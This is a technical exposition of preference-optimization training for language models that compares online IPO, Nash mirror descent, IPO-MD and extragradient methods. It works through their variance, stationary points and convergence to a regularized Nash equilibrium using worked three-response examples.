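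Suppose a model in the three-response example can't distinguish A from C and always gives them equal probability. Training can then change only how often it answers B, and at τ = 0.1 online training converges to about (0.13, 0.74, 0.13). This is an equilibrium among policies with the same limitation, but it puts B first, unlike the equilibrium of the full game. The example is deliberately crude, and a large language model can distinguish far more than this. But the theorem doesn't determine how large the gap between the two equilibria is in a real model, which has to be measured. In a neural network, the payoff is also no longer a concave function of the parameters, and Tiapkin and colleagues note that without further assumptions, training can't be guaranteed to reach the best policy.

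Both results also concern the expected gradient, which is averaged over every pair the policy might produce. A real training step estimates this gradient from a small batch of pairs, so its direction has random error. The preferences in the formula come from the preference model, so if that model overrates long answers, the equilibrium policy will favor them too.

The proofs identify the equilibrium as the point where training can stop, but they don't show that training reaches it. Tiapkin and colleagues credit the 2024 paper with showing that online IPO converges to the equilibrium, though without a rate, but its propositions don't establish convergence at all. Even when an update rule has only one resting point, the policy can circle that point forever. Whether online IPO converges depends on the step size, the preferences and τ, and needs a separate analysis.

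### Learning from both responses

If online IPO and self-play have the same expected direction, the main theoretical argument for the IPO loss is that it makes better use of each pair of responses. Ordinary self-play draws a response y from the policy and y' from the opponent, then changes the probability of y according to which one wins, using y' only for comparison. Online IPO raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, so both responses contribute to the gradient. Calandriello and colleagues call this a contrastive update. Since the opponent is a copy of the policy, y' carries as much information as y.

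To compare the two, they write f(y, y') = p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τh(y, y') for the gap between the preference margin and what the policy currently reflects. The one-sided and two-sided estimates of the self-play gradient are

one-sided: f(y, y') ∇log π(y)

two-sided: (1/2) f(y, y') [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')]

Both have the self-play gradient as their average. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the two-sided estimate has no more variance than the one-sided estimate if

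E_{y,y' ∼ π} [f(y, y')² ∇log π(y) · ∇log π(y')] ≥ 0

The dot product in this condition is positive when a parameter change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely, and negative when it makes the other less likely. It averages to zero for independent draws from π, so whether the condition holds depends on how f² weights the pairs. The condition requires that the pairs with the largest gaps tend not to have negative dot products. Whether a language model meets it depends on both the network and the preference model.

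The conclusion holds even without the condition. Swapping y and y' in the one-sided estimate gives another estimate with the same mean and variance, and the two-sided estimate is the average of the two. The average of two quantities with equal variance never has a higher variance than either one. The condition guarantees the stronger result that the variance falls by at least half, because it rules out a positive correlation between the two estimates.

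With two responses and an unrestricted policy, the condition fails everywhere except at the equilibrium, since raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of the other. The two-sided estimate is still no worse in this case. The two estimates have equal variance when the policy samples each response half the time, and the two-sided estimate has about 44% less variance when the policy samples one of them 90% of the time.

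Tiapkin and colleagues connect this saving to REINFORCE, a standard way to train a policy on rewards. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by its reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward first makes the results less noisy, and the leave-one-out version uses the average reward of the other samples in the group as that baseline. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the gradient of online IPO on a sampled pair matches a leave-one-out estimate with a group of two, apart from a constant factor and a cap on extreme values. Self-play can therefore get the same saving if the developer applies its update to both orders of the pair and averages the results.

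The comparison also favors online IPO somewhat more than a comparison with self-play as developers have run it. The one-sided estimate includes a term for the opponent's log-ratio, τ log[π(y')/π_ref(y')], which the self-play gradient of Munos and colleagues leaves out. This term doesn't change the average but can add noise, so the proof doesn't show that online IPO has lower variance than their algorithm. The two-sided update also takes more computation per pair because it requires a gradient calculation for both responses.

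## How does online IPO relate to Nash mirror descent?

Calandriello and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 2024 paper to show "the equivalence between two recent alignment methods", IPO and Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD). Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to find the regularized Nash equilibrium. The claim holds in a narrower form. Offline IPO isn't equivalent to Nash-MD, because its opponent never changes. The equilibrium is a stationary point of online IPO, and Nash-MD approaches the same policy as its step size shrinks. The expected gradient of online IPO also matches that of Nash-MD-PG, the version of Nash-MD for language models, but only at the setting that removes Nash-MD's new feature.

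### Two updates that differ in the opponent

Mirror descent improves a probability distribution in steps and uses a KL penalty to keep each new distribution close to the last. Online mirror descent applies this to a payoff that changes over time, here because the opponent is the current policy. Each step starts from the net payoff of every response, the quantity that also appeared in the gradient of online IPO. With step size η, the next policy is the q that maximizes

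η Σ_y q(y) [p(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] − KL(q‖π)

The solution multiplies each current probability by an exponential of η times its net payoff. Taking logarithms and collecting terms gives

online mirror descent: log π_next(y) = (1 − ητ) log π(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ π) + c

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. The Nash-MD update has the same form but a different opponent:

Nash-MD: log π_next(y) = (1 − ητ) log π(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ m) + c

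Here m is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy,

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ)

Online mirror descent and Nash-MD both move log π a fraction ητ of the way toward log π_ref and then add η times a win rate. Online mirror descent uses the win rate against π itself, while Nash-MD uses the win rate against a version of π moved partway toward π_ref.

Online mirror descent and Nash-MD barely differ after one step in the three-response example, with τ = 0.1, a uniform π_ref and the offline policy (0.07, 0.92, 0.02) as the starting point. At η = 1.25, so that ητ = 0.125, online mirror descent moves to about (0.102, 0.883, 0.015) and Nash-MD to about (0.101, 0.883, 0.015). The opponents in the two algorithms differ by an amount roughly proportional to ητ, and the update multiplies the resulting difference in win rates by η again. As η shrinks, the two algorithms therefore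 follow the same path. With a constant η, however, online mirror descent stops changing exactly at the regularized Nash equilibrium, while Nash-MD stops at a different policy, the best response to its own mixture.

At the other extreme, when η = 1/τ, the current policy enters the online mirror descent update only as the opponent. The next policy is then the full best response to the current one. IPO finds the same policy if training fully minimizes the loss on pairs from the current policy before drawing new ones.

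### Why Nash-MD uses a mixture

If online mirror descent leads exactly to the equilibrium when it settles, the mixture needs a justification. Munos and colleagues give one based on how such algorithms behave before they settle. The usual guarantees for online mirror descent concern the average of all the policies along the way, because the policies themselves can circle the equilibrium. Using that average would mean storing many copies of a large language model and sampling from them. Munos and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the final policy, and the mixture gives them one using only π and π_ref. Their theorem bounds the distance to the equilibrium π∗ after each step:

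KL(π∗‖π_next) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π∗‖π) + 2η²

With a constant step size, the last term never vanishes. If the step size instead shrinks as η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, the distance falls to zero.

The proof shows what the mixture contributes. Nash-MD can be written as choosing the q that maximizes η p(q ≻ m) − KL(q‖m), so m is both the opponent and the policy from which the step starts. A standard inequality for mirror descent then gives

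KL(π∗‖π_next) ≤ KL(π∗‖m) + η[1/2 − p(π∗ ≻ m)] + 2η²

The definition of m gives a second inequality:

KL(π∗‖m) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π∗‖π) + ητ[KL(π∗‖π_ref) − KL(m‖π_ref)]

The win rate and the KL terms add up to a payoff in the regularized game. This gives the bound in the theorem plus an extra term, η[1/2 − G(π∗, m)]. The equilibrium policy earns at least 1/2 against every opponent, so the extra term is never positive and we can drop it.

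Online mirror descent maximizes η p(q ≻ π) − KL(q‖m), so its step starts from m but its opponent is π. In the same calculation, η[G(m, π) − G(π∗, π)] replaces the extra term. This can be positive because m may do better than π∗ against π. A proof for online mirror descent therefore needs a further argument or assumption, though this doesn't show that the method fails.

### What is equivalent at β = 0

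Neither update is practical for a language model as written, because c requires a sum over every possible response. Nash-MD-PG replaces the exact update with a policy gradient. It samples a response y from π and a rival y' from the mixture, and moves the parameters in the direction

[p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] ∇log π(y)

It also sets the mixing weight independently of the step size. The mixture becomes m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β, where the developer chooses a fixed β between 0 and 1. In the theorem, the corresponding weight is ητ = 2/(t + 2), which starts at 1, reaches 0.125 at step 14 and continues toward zero. Munos and colleagues suggest that future work could let β decay to bring the practical algorithm closer to the theory.

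The opponent is always π_ref at β = 1 and the current policy at β = 0. When β = 0, Nash-MD-PG therefore becomes self-play, and its expected update has the same direction as online IPO's. Calandriello and colleagues prove this equivalence.

But setting β = 0 also removes the mixture, which was the only difference between Nash-MD and online mirror descent, so the theorem about Nash-MD does not apply to online IPO. Munos and colleagues describe online IPO as a deep-learning version of online mirror descent, which is the better of the two descriptions because the opponent and the penalty are the same. The steps still differ in a way that depends on how the pairs are sampled.

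### IPO-MD

To get an IPO counterpart of Nash-MD-PG for β > 0, Calandriello and colleagues draw both responses from the mixture. They call the algorithm IPO-MD:

IPO-MD loss = E_{y,y' ∼ sg[m]} (h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²

IPO-MD is online IPO at β = 0 and IPO on pairs sampled from π_ref at β = 1. Mixing π with the data policy μ instead would interpolate between online IPO and the original offline IPO, but developers often have only the responses sampled from μ, not the model itself.

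The resting point follows from the result for offline IPO, with m as the policy that produced the data:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ m)/τ)

Nash-MD-PG with the same β has the same fixed point. At that point, the policy in both methods is a best response to a mixture that includes the policy itself.

The paths toward that point differ. Write u(y) = p(y ≻ m) − τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for the net payoff of a response against the mixture, and ū for its average under m. The two expected updates move the parameters in the directions

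Nash-MD-PG: Σ_y π(y) [u(y) − ū] ∇log π(y)

IPO-MD: (4/τ) Σ_y m(y) [u(y) − ū] ∇log π(y)

Proposition 5.1 of the 2024 paper compares the Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD updates. Both use the same payoffs, but Nash-MD-PG weights each response by its probability under the current policy π, while IPO-MD uses its probability under the mixture m. Before rescaling, the probability under m is the probability under π multiplied by (π_ref/π)^β. If training has made a response a hundred million times less likely than under π_ref, then at β = 0.125 IPO-MD gives it ten times the weight that Nash-MD-PG does. IPO-MD therefore continues to learn about responses that the current policy almost never produces.

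The published proposition omits ū. This makes no difference for Nash-MD-PG, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π, but its average under m is generally not zero. The proof treats that average as zero too, which is wrong because the mixture's normalizing constant also changes with the model's parameters. Without ū, the formula would give a nonzero gradient for IPO-MD at its own resting point, where every u(y) equals ū. The error affects only the formula for β > 0. The two algorithms still share a resting point, and a developer who trains with IPO-MD differentiates the loss itself, which gives the correct gradient.

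### The mixture is the equilibrium

For β > 0, the policy that IPO-MD trains isn't quite the equilibrium of the original game. Proposition 5.2 identifies a policy that is an equilibrium, though of a slightly different game. At the resting point, substitute the formula for π into the definition of the mixture:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β

∝ [π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ m)/τ)]^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β

= π_ref(y) exp((1 − β) p(y ≻ m)/τ)

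The last line is the condition for a regularized Nash equilibrium, with τ/(1 − β) in place of τ. So the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with stronger regularization, and the trained policy is the best response to that mixture at the original τ.

Calandriello and colleagues got their best summarization results from IPO-MD with β = 0.125 and τ = 1. With these settings, the mixture is the equilibrium at a regularization strength of 1/0.875, or about 1.14. The trained policy's log-odds are 1.14 times as far from π_ref's as the mixture's are. A developer who wanted an exact equilibrium at τ = 1 could train with τ = 0.875 and answer prompts from the mixture, but sampling whole responses from the exact mixture is impractical.

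The three-response example gives an idea of the size of the effect:

| Setting | Equilibrium at τ | IPO-MD mixture, β = 0.125 | IPO-MD trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | (0.358, 0.367, 0.275) | (0.355, 0.363, 0.282) | (0.358, 0.367, 0.275) |
| τ = 0.1 | (0.636, 0.305, 0.059) | (0.602, 0.329, 0.069) | (0.631, 0.316, 0.053) |

At τ = 1, the trained policy agrees with the equilibrium of the original game to three decimal places. At τ = 0.1, the two differ slightly. In both rows, the trained policy is closer to the original equilibrium than the mixture is.

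A large β can change the outcome more. Since π_ref is uniform, the mixture and the trained policy rank the responses in the same order. The equilibrium puts B first when the regularization strength is above 0.49. At τ = 0.1, IPO-MD therefore favors B over A once 0.1/(1 − β) passes 0.49, which happens at a β of about 0.80. At β = 1, the trained policy is the one that offline IPO learns from uniform data.

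### Separating the pairs from the opponent

The version of online IPO with uniform pairs that Zhou and colleagues analyze is a special case of a more general loss, which draws the pair from a distribution ρ and sets its target using an opponent μ:

generalized IPO loss = E_{(y,y') ∼ ρ} (h(y, y') − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ)²

Computing the exact win rates would take many comparisons, so Zhou and colleagues replace them with labels from a third response. They draw y'' from μ, compare it with y and with y', and record 1 for each comparison that y'' loses and 0 for each that it wins. They prove that using these labels leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the part of the squared error that depends on both the policy and the labels is linear in the labels. Online IPO needs only one comparison, because its pair and its opponent come from the same policy.

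To see how the two distributions affect training, suppose each response has its own adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, with π(y) ∝ exp(θ(y)). Define the error of a response as

d(y) = θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − p(y ≻ μ)/τ

The term inside the square is then d(y) − d(y'). The loss is zero when all responses have the same error, and this makes π the best response to μ. If ρ draws the two responses independently from a distribution r, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ(y) is

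4 r(y) [d(y) − d̄]

where d̄ is the average error under r.

First let r be uniform over n possible responses. The derivative is (4/n)[d(y) − d̄], so a gradient step with learning rate ητn/4 subtracts ητd(y) from each logit, apart from a constant that has no effect on the policy:

θ_next(y) = (1 − ητ) θ(y) + ητ θ_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ μ) + constant

This is exactly online mirror descent when μ is the current policy, held constant by a stop-gradient, and Nash-MD when μ is the Nash-MD mixture.

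Online IPO draws the pairs from π, so its derivative is 4π(y)[d(y) − d̄]. The errors are the same as in online mirror descent, but each is multiplied by the response's current probability. In matrix form, the gradient is the vector of errors times 4(diag(π) − ππᵀ), where diag(π) has the probabilities on its diagonal. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* calls the matrix that depends on ρ a preconditioner, which is a matrix that rescales an algorithm's steps.

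The rescaling can greatly shrink the updates to rare responses. If a response's net payoff exceeds the average by 0.3, online mirror descent raises its logit by 0.3η relative to the average, whether its probability is one half or one in a million. With pairs sampled from π, the increase is 500,000 times smaller for the rare response than for the common one, because the policy rarely produces it. In the three-response example, a step from (0.07, 0.92, 0.02) raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.35η under online mirror descent and by 0.13η under online IPO with the same learning rate of ητn/4.

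Online IPO is not a mirror descent step, even in a small problem where each response has its own logit. A good answer that π_ref almost never gives can take much longer to emerge under online IPO. Uniform sampling avoids this in theory, but it is infeasible for a language model. Any practical version has to approximate it over a much smaller set of responses, which loses the exact match with online mirror descent. A neural network also breaks the match because it can't adjust each logit separately.

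The same calculation covers the other algorithms in this family:

| Pairs drawn from | Opponent | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Data policy | Data policy | Offline IPO |
| Current policy | Current policy | Online IPO |
| Current policy | Mixture | Nash-MD-PG |
| Mixture | Mixture | IPO-MD |
| All responses equally | Current policy | Online mirror descent |
| All responses equally | Mixture with β = ητ | Nash-MD |

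For the policy-gradient methods, only the expected direction of the update matches, not its length or noise. Algorithms with the same opponent have the same stationary point, provided that the pairs cover all responses and the mixing weights are equal. Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD therefore share a stationary point, although they weight responses differently during training.

### A two-step update from the same loss

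Mirror descent defines each new policy as the solution of a maximization problem. For neural networks, developers usually approximate that solution with a few gradient steps, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the errors accumulate across updates. A single gradient step on the generalized loss avoids the maximization problem. Zhou and colleagues use this to build Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), which takes two such steps per update.

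EGPO first takes a trial step from the current logits θ against the current policy π, which produces a trial policy π_half. It then returns to θ and takes the actual step against π_half. Both steps use uniform pairs and the learning rate ητn/4, so substituting the derivative gives, apart from constants,

θ_half(y) = (1 − ητ) θ(y) + ητ θ_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ π)

θ_next(y) = (1 − ητ) θ(y) + ητ θ_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ π_half)

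The trial step is ordinary online mirror descent. The actual step accounts for how the opponent is about to change, which matters most when preferences are cyclic.

In the three-person circle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁. Suppose the policy starts at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with a uniform π_ref, τ = 0.1 and η = 5. This step size is far larger than EGPO's convergence theorem permits, but it makes the effect visible. Online mirror descent moves the policy to (0.45, 0.19, 0.36). It raises the probability of y₃, which beats the common response y₁, and slightly lowers that of y₂, which was already too low. EGPO treats this new policy as a trial. Against the trial policy, y₃ has less of an advantage and y₂ does better than y₁, so EGPO's actual step leads to (0.41, 0.25, 0.34), which is closer to the equilibrium of one third each.

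Each EGPO update needs a second round of sampling, comparison and gradient computation. EGPO's exact form also requires uniformly sampled pairs. If the pairs came from the current policy, both steps would shrink the updates of rare responses, as in online IPO.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, INPO, that instead keeps the inner problem and solves it with a squared loss on pairs of responses from the current policy π. For each pair, the target for the new policy's log-odds is ητ times the log-odds under π_ref, plus (1 − ητ) times the log-odds under π, plus η/2 in favor of the preferred response. Each round starts with the new policy equal to π, so the error on every pair is at first exactly ητ times the IPO error, and the first gradient step has the same direction as a step of online IPO. Minimizing the loss fully completes the mirror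 descent update.

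## Does training reach the equilibrium?

Online IPO has one fixed point, the regularized Nash equilibrium, but the policy can circle it without converging. Convergence depends mainly on how far each update moves the policy. Small mirror descent steps converge even when preferences are cyclic. Iterated IPO, which fully minimizes the loss in each round before drawing new pairs, can overshoot so far that it never converges.

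### How large a step can be

In a stronger version of the earlier three-response circle, people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁ with probability 0.8 each, so the preference margin a is 0.3. With a uniform π_ref, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability at any τ. The calculations below apply the online mirror descent update to this example and don't come from an experiment.

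Suppose the log-probabilities differ from their equilibrium values by small errors x₁, x₂ and x₃ that sum to zero. The probabilities are then off by about a third of these amounts, so the win rate of y₁ is about 1/2 + (a/3)(x₂ − x₃). One step of size η turns x₁ into

(1 − ητ) x₁ + (ηa/3)(x₂ − x₃)

and does the same for the other two errors around the circle. The pull toward π_ref shrinks the error, while the win rates push it sideways, at a right angle to its current direction. In complex numbers, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ητ ± iηa/√3. The length of this multiplier follows from Pythagoras, and the error shrinks if

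(1 − ητ)² + η²a²/3 < 1, or equivalently η < 2τ/(τ² + a²/3)

At τ = 0.1, the step size limit is η = 5. The best step size is half that, 2.5, and it shrinks the error by 13% with each update. Without regularization (τ = 0), the multiplier has magnitude greater than 1 for every step size, so the policy always spirals outward.

A full round of iterated IPO corresponds to a step size of η = 1/τ. At this step size, the pull toward the old policy vanishes, and each round multiplies a small error by a factor of magnitude a/(√3τ). Full rounds converge only if τ is above a/√3, about 0.173. At τ = 0.1, the step size is 10, twice the limit for convergence, and each round makes a small error 73% larger.

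The error stays bounded because a full round leaves the log-odds within 1/τ of those of π_ref. Starting from (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the fifth round produces a policy that answers y₃ about 86% of the time. The sixth round's policy answers y₂ about as often, and the seventh's answers y₁. Each of these policies beats the one before it about two times in three. A developer who only compared each model with its predecessor would see steady progress, even though the policy was cycling through the same three answers.

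A group of people with consistent individual rankings could not produce a cycle this strong. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the three probabilities can average at most two-thirds. In the earlier three-person example, all three equal two-thirds, which makes a = 1/6, and full rounds converge near the equilibrium at any τ above 0.096. A preference model can exceed this limit, as can people who judge different pairs by different standards.

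With three responses, the strength of the rotation depends on the sum of the margins around the circle. Full rounds that start near the equilibrium converge to it if τ exceeds the absolute value of that sum times √(π∗(y₁) π∗(y₂) π∗(y₃)). In the earlier example with A, B and C, the sum is 0.1 + 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.45 and the threshold is 0.048. At τ = 0.1, one full round moves the offline policy (0.07, 0.92, 0.02) to about (0.71, 0.28, 0.004), and five rounds bring it within 0.01 of the equilibrium. If the margins are additive, the sum is zero and one round reaches the equilibrium exactly. Large steps are therefore a problem when cycles are strong and regularization is weak.

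### Iterated IPO with a moving reference

Chen and colleagues analyze a broader family of iterated methods, in which the reference policy can also change between rounds. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each method. The reference-refresh weight α sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, and the on-policy share λ is the fraction of responses that come from the current policy. The other responses come from a fixed data policy μ₀. After each round, with μ = λπ + (1 − λ)μ₀, the new policy is

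log π_next(y) = α log π(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + p(y ≻ μ)/τ + c

For the three-response circle with uniform π_ref and μ₀, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates instead of converging if

α² + λ²a²/(3τ²) > 1

Iterated IPO has α = 0 and λ = 1, which gives the same threshold of τ = a/√3. A mirror descent step of size η corresponds to a round with α = 1 − ητ, λ = 1 and regularization strength 1/η, which gives the limit on η found above. If α = 1, every round uses the latest model as its reference. The left side then exceeds 1 at any τ if some of the data is on-policy, so training always cycles in this example.

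From this condition, Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller α, a smaller λ or a larger τ. All three help, but they also change where training ends up. If the policy settles, it satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/((1 − α)τ))

Refreshing the reference reduces the effective regularization strength from τ to (1 − α)τ. Reducing λ makes the policy a best response to a mixture that includes μ₀, and μ₀ usually isn't the equilibrium. In the three-response circle, full rounds at τ = 0.1 converge when λ is below 0.58, but they reach the equilibrium only because μ₀ is uniform.

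A developer who wants the equilibrium at a given τ can instead refresh the reference and strengthen the regularization within each round to compensate. For τ = 0.1, a round with α = 0.75 and strength 0.4 is exactly one mirror descent step with η = 2.5. It converges, while a full round with a fixed reference and strength 0.1 doesn't. The INPO loss from the previous section does the same, with α = 1 − ητ. Refreshing the reference destabilizes training if the regularization strength in each round stays the same, but makes the steps small when combined with stronger regularization.

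Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point and for any preferences:

α + (λ/(2τ)) ‖M‖ < 1

M is the table of preference margins, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. In the three-response circle, ‖M‖ = √3a, about 0.52, so iterated IPO is guaranteed to converge for τ above about 0.26. It becomes unstable only below 0.173. The guaranteed threshold is higher because the proof covers the most sensitive possible policy, which is split evenly between two responses. At that policy, a change in log-odds has 1.5 times as much effect as at the equilibrium.

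With many responses this guarantee becomes very weak, because ‖M‖ can be as large as half the number of rivals. For a thousand responses, the worst-case condition requires τ to be above about 250. We can avoid this problem by measuring the distance between two policies as D, the largest difference between them in the log-odds of any pair of responses. The probability of any set of responses then differs by at most D/4 between the two policies, and the gap between two responses' win rates against them differs by at most D/2. A full round divides this win-rate difference by τ, so the new distance is at most D/(2τ). Iterated IPO therefore converges whenever τ is above 1/2, however many responses there are. At τ = 1, the value that gave Calandriello and colleagues their best summarization results, every full round at least halves the distance to the equilibrium, provided that training minimizes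 the loss exactly.

### Collapse onto one response

When preferences have no cycles, iterated training can concentrate nearly all probability on one response. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences in which each response does strictly better than the one ranked just below it against at least one rival. With a fully refreshed reference, the probability of the top response tends to 1.

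Suppose 60% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, τ = 1 and π_ref is uniform. Each round adds 0.1 to the reference's log-odds of y₁. If the reference is fixed, the policy settles at 52.5% for y₁ after one round. If α = 0.9, it settles at 73%. If α = 1, each round penalizes only the distance from the previous model, so the additions accumulate. After 50 rounds the policy answers y₁ 99.3% of the time, even though only 60% of people prefer it.

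For α below 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the probability of the top response eventually stays above

1 − 1/(exp(λδ/(2(1 − α)τ)) − 1)

where δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap in win rate against μ₀ between neighbors in the ranking. This approaches 1 as (1 − α)τ approaches zero. They call the result a collapse, but it is also what the formula for the settled policy predicts when the effective regularization is weak. Training hasn't failed to find its target in this case. The developer has chosen a target close to a single response, perhaps without realizing that α affects it.

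The bound is uninformative for fully on-policy data, since δ is zero when λ = 1. It also omits π_ref, so it can't hold for every reference policy as stated. Suppose 90% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, with τ = 0.01, α = 0 and λ = 1/2. The bound gives y₁ a probability above 99.3%. Training adds 40 to the log-odds of y₁, but if they start at −60 under π_ref, they end at −20, and the policy almost never answers y₁. Repeated rounds dilute the influence of the policy that training starts from, but π_ref keeps its full weight in the settled policy whenever α is below 1. In that case, Chen and colleagues' argument that repeated rounds dilute the influence of a fixed reference doesn't hold.

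They tested both effects on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. They took four responses to each prompt. For each pair, they picked one quality at random and used σ to convert the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic tables of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They then applied the update formula 3,000 times to each table, without training a language model. On the cyclic tables, the policy fluctuated more on average as α or λ/τ increased. On the strongly transitive tables, its entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, fell almost to zero.

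The experiment supports the theory of the update, but it is weak evidence that human preferences cause oscillation. The random choice of qualities created the cycles. If one quality had decided all the pairs for a prompt, the preferences would have followed the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cycles. A person might compare one pair on accuracy and the next on brevity, but HelpSteer doesn't record anyone doing so.

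### Does mirror descent converge without averaging?

The stability calculation covers only small errors in one example. For the general case, published results appear to conflict on whether the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium, which is called last-iterate convergence. Zhou and colleagues list online mirror descent as converging only on average, even in the regularized game. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* gives a last-iterate bound for it, but the bound includes an error that remains unless the step size shrinks. Other work proves that the final policy converges to the equilibrium with a constant step size.

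The results conflict partly because they concern two different games, one with regularization and one without. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that mirror descent can cycle or behave chaotically in games without regularization, though its average still converges. The paper also notes that with regularization, standard methods can achieve linear last-iterate convergence, in which the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The policy then converges to the equilibrium of the regularized game, which is the equilibrium IPO is meant to find.

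Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) prove such a result in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, penalizes distance from both the current policy and a fixed "magnet", here π_ref. It converges linearly if its step size is at most τ/L², where L measures how strongly one player's payoffs respond to a change in the other's policy. In the preference game L is at most 1/2, because no margin exceeds 1/2. They also show that the algorithm is ordinary mirror descent on the regularized objective with a rescaled step. In terms of the η used here, their condition becomes

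η ≤ 4τ/(1 + 4τ²)

and each step multiplies the bound on KL(π∗‖π) by 1 − ητ. They found the predicted exponential convergence in small games as well, including positions from the board game Diplomacy with up to 50 actions per player.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches the same rate with a proof written for the preference game. The proof fills the gap that remained when the argument for Nash-MD failed to carry over to online mirror descent. Let π₊ be the policy after one step from π. Subtract the equilibrium condition from the update, multiply by π₊(y) − π∗(y) and sum over all responses. The result is

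KL(π∗‖π₊) = (1 − ητ)[KL(π∗‖π) − KL(π₊‖π)] − ητ KL(π₊‖π∗) + ηR

R = Σ_y [π₊(y) − π∗(y)] [p(y ≻ π) − p(y ≻ π₊)]

Only the term R can push the policy away from the equilibrium. It arises because the step is computed against the old opponent, π, but the opponent will be π₊ after the step. If the step could be computed against π₊, R would be zero and any step size would work.

The size of R is limited by how far the policy moved and how far it still has to go. Because no margin exceeds 1/2, R is at most the square root of KL(π₊‖π) KL(π₊‖π∗). This means that ηR is at most

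(η/(4τ)) KL(π₊‖π) + ητ KL(π₊‖π∗)

The last term cancels the matching term in the equation for KL(π∗‖π₊). The other is no larger than (1 − ητ) KL(π₊‖π) provided that η ≤ 4τ/(1 + 4τ²), which is again the condition of Sokota and colleagues. What remains is

KL(π∗‖π₊) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π∗‖π)

The argument does not require transitive preferences or a limit on the number of responses. Online mirror descent with exact updates and small steps therefore converges in the last iterate. The entry in Zhou and colleagues' table reflects the classical guarantee rather than a limit of the algorithm. The residual error in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* likewise comes from its upper bound. An exact mirror descent step that starts at the equilibrium stays there, whatever the step size.

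At τ = 0.1, the general condition allows step sizes up to 0.385, and at that maximum the bound on the KL divergence halves about every 18 steps. In the 80–20 circle no margin exceeds 0.3, so the condition loosens to η ≤ 1. This is still conservative, since the true limit near the equilibrium is 5. The guarantee doesn't extend to full rounds, which fail in the same example. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves last-iterate convergence for a carefully chosen step size, and concludes that, as far as is known, exponentially fast convergence under general preferences requires a penalty on distance from the current policy. Mirror descent has that penalty, unlike a full round of iterated IPO.

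### What the extra step in EGPO gains

EGPO's trial step reduces R because the trial policy is closer to π₊ than π is. The table shows the effect in the 80–20 circle at τ = 0.1. Each entry, calculated from the update formulas, is the factor by which one update multiplies a small error.

| Step size η | Online mirror descent | EGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
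| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 3.00 |

An EGPO update needs two rounds of comparisons, so it is fair to measure it against two mirror descent steps. At η = 1, two mirror descent steps multiply the error by 0.84 and do slightly better than one EGPO update. At η = 4, EGPO does much better. At η = 10, an EGPO update performs two full rounds of iterated IPO, and the error triples.

The gain is much larger when regularization is weak. At τ = 0.01, mirror descent with its best step size needs about 420 steps to halve the error, because the pull toward π_ref barely outweighs the rotation. EGPO with η = 4 needs fewer than four updates.

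The theorem of Zhou and colleagues covers much smaller steps. With n possible responses and η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1), the policy π_T after T updates from a starting policy π_start satisfies

E[KL(π∗‖π_T)] ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π∗‖π_start) + 4σ² log(3n)/τ

where σ² measures the random error in the estimated win rates. Exact win rates make the last term zero, and convergence is linear. With noisy ones, the policy is only guaranteed to approach a neighborhood of the equilibrium, at the same rate.

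For a language model, n is extremely large, so the theorem would allow almost no movement. This restriction comes from a loose inequality in the proof, which bounds a quantity by n even though that quantity can't exceed the largest preference probability, which is at most 1. Replacing n with 1 in that inequality permits any η up to 1/(τ + 3). The number of updates required for the guarantee then grows like 1/τ as τ shrinks, compared with 1/τ² for mirror descent.

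The noise term is harder to dismiss. If each win rate comes from a single comparison, σ² can be as large as 1/4. At that value, with ten responses and τ = 0.1, the term equals 34, while a uniform policy is never more than 2.3 from any equilibrium. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 340 comparisons per response at every half-step. The bound may be pessimistic, but it doesn't guarantee that training gets close to the equilibrium at the sample sizes developers can afford.

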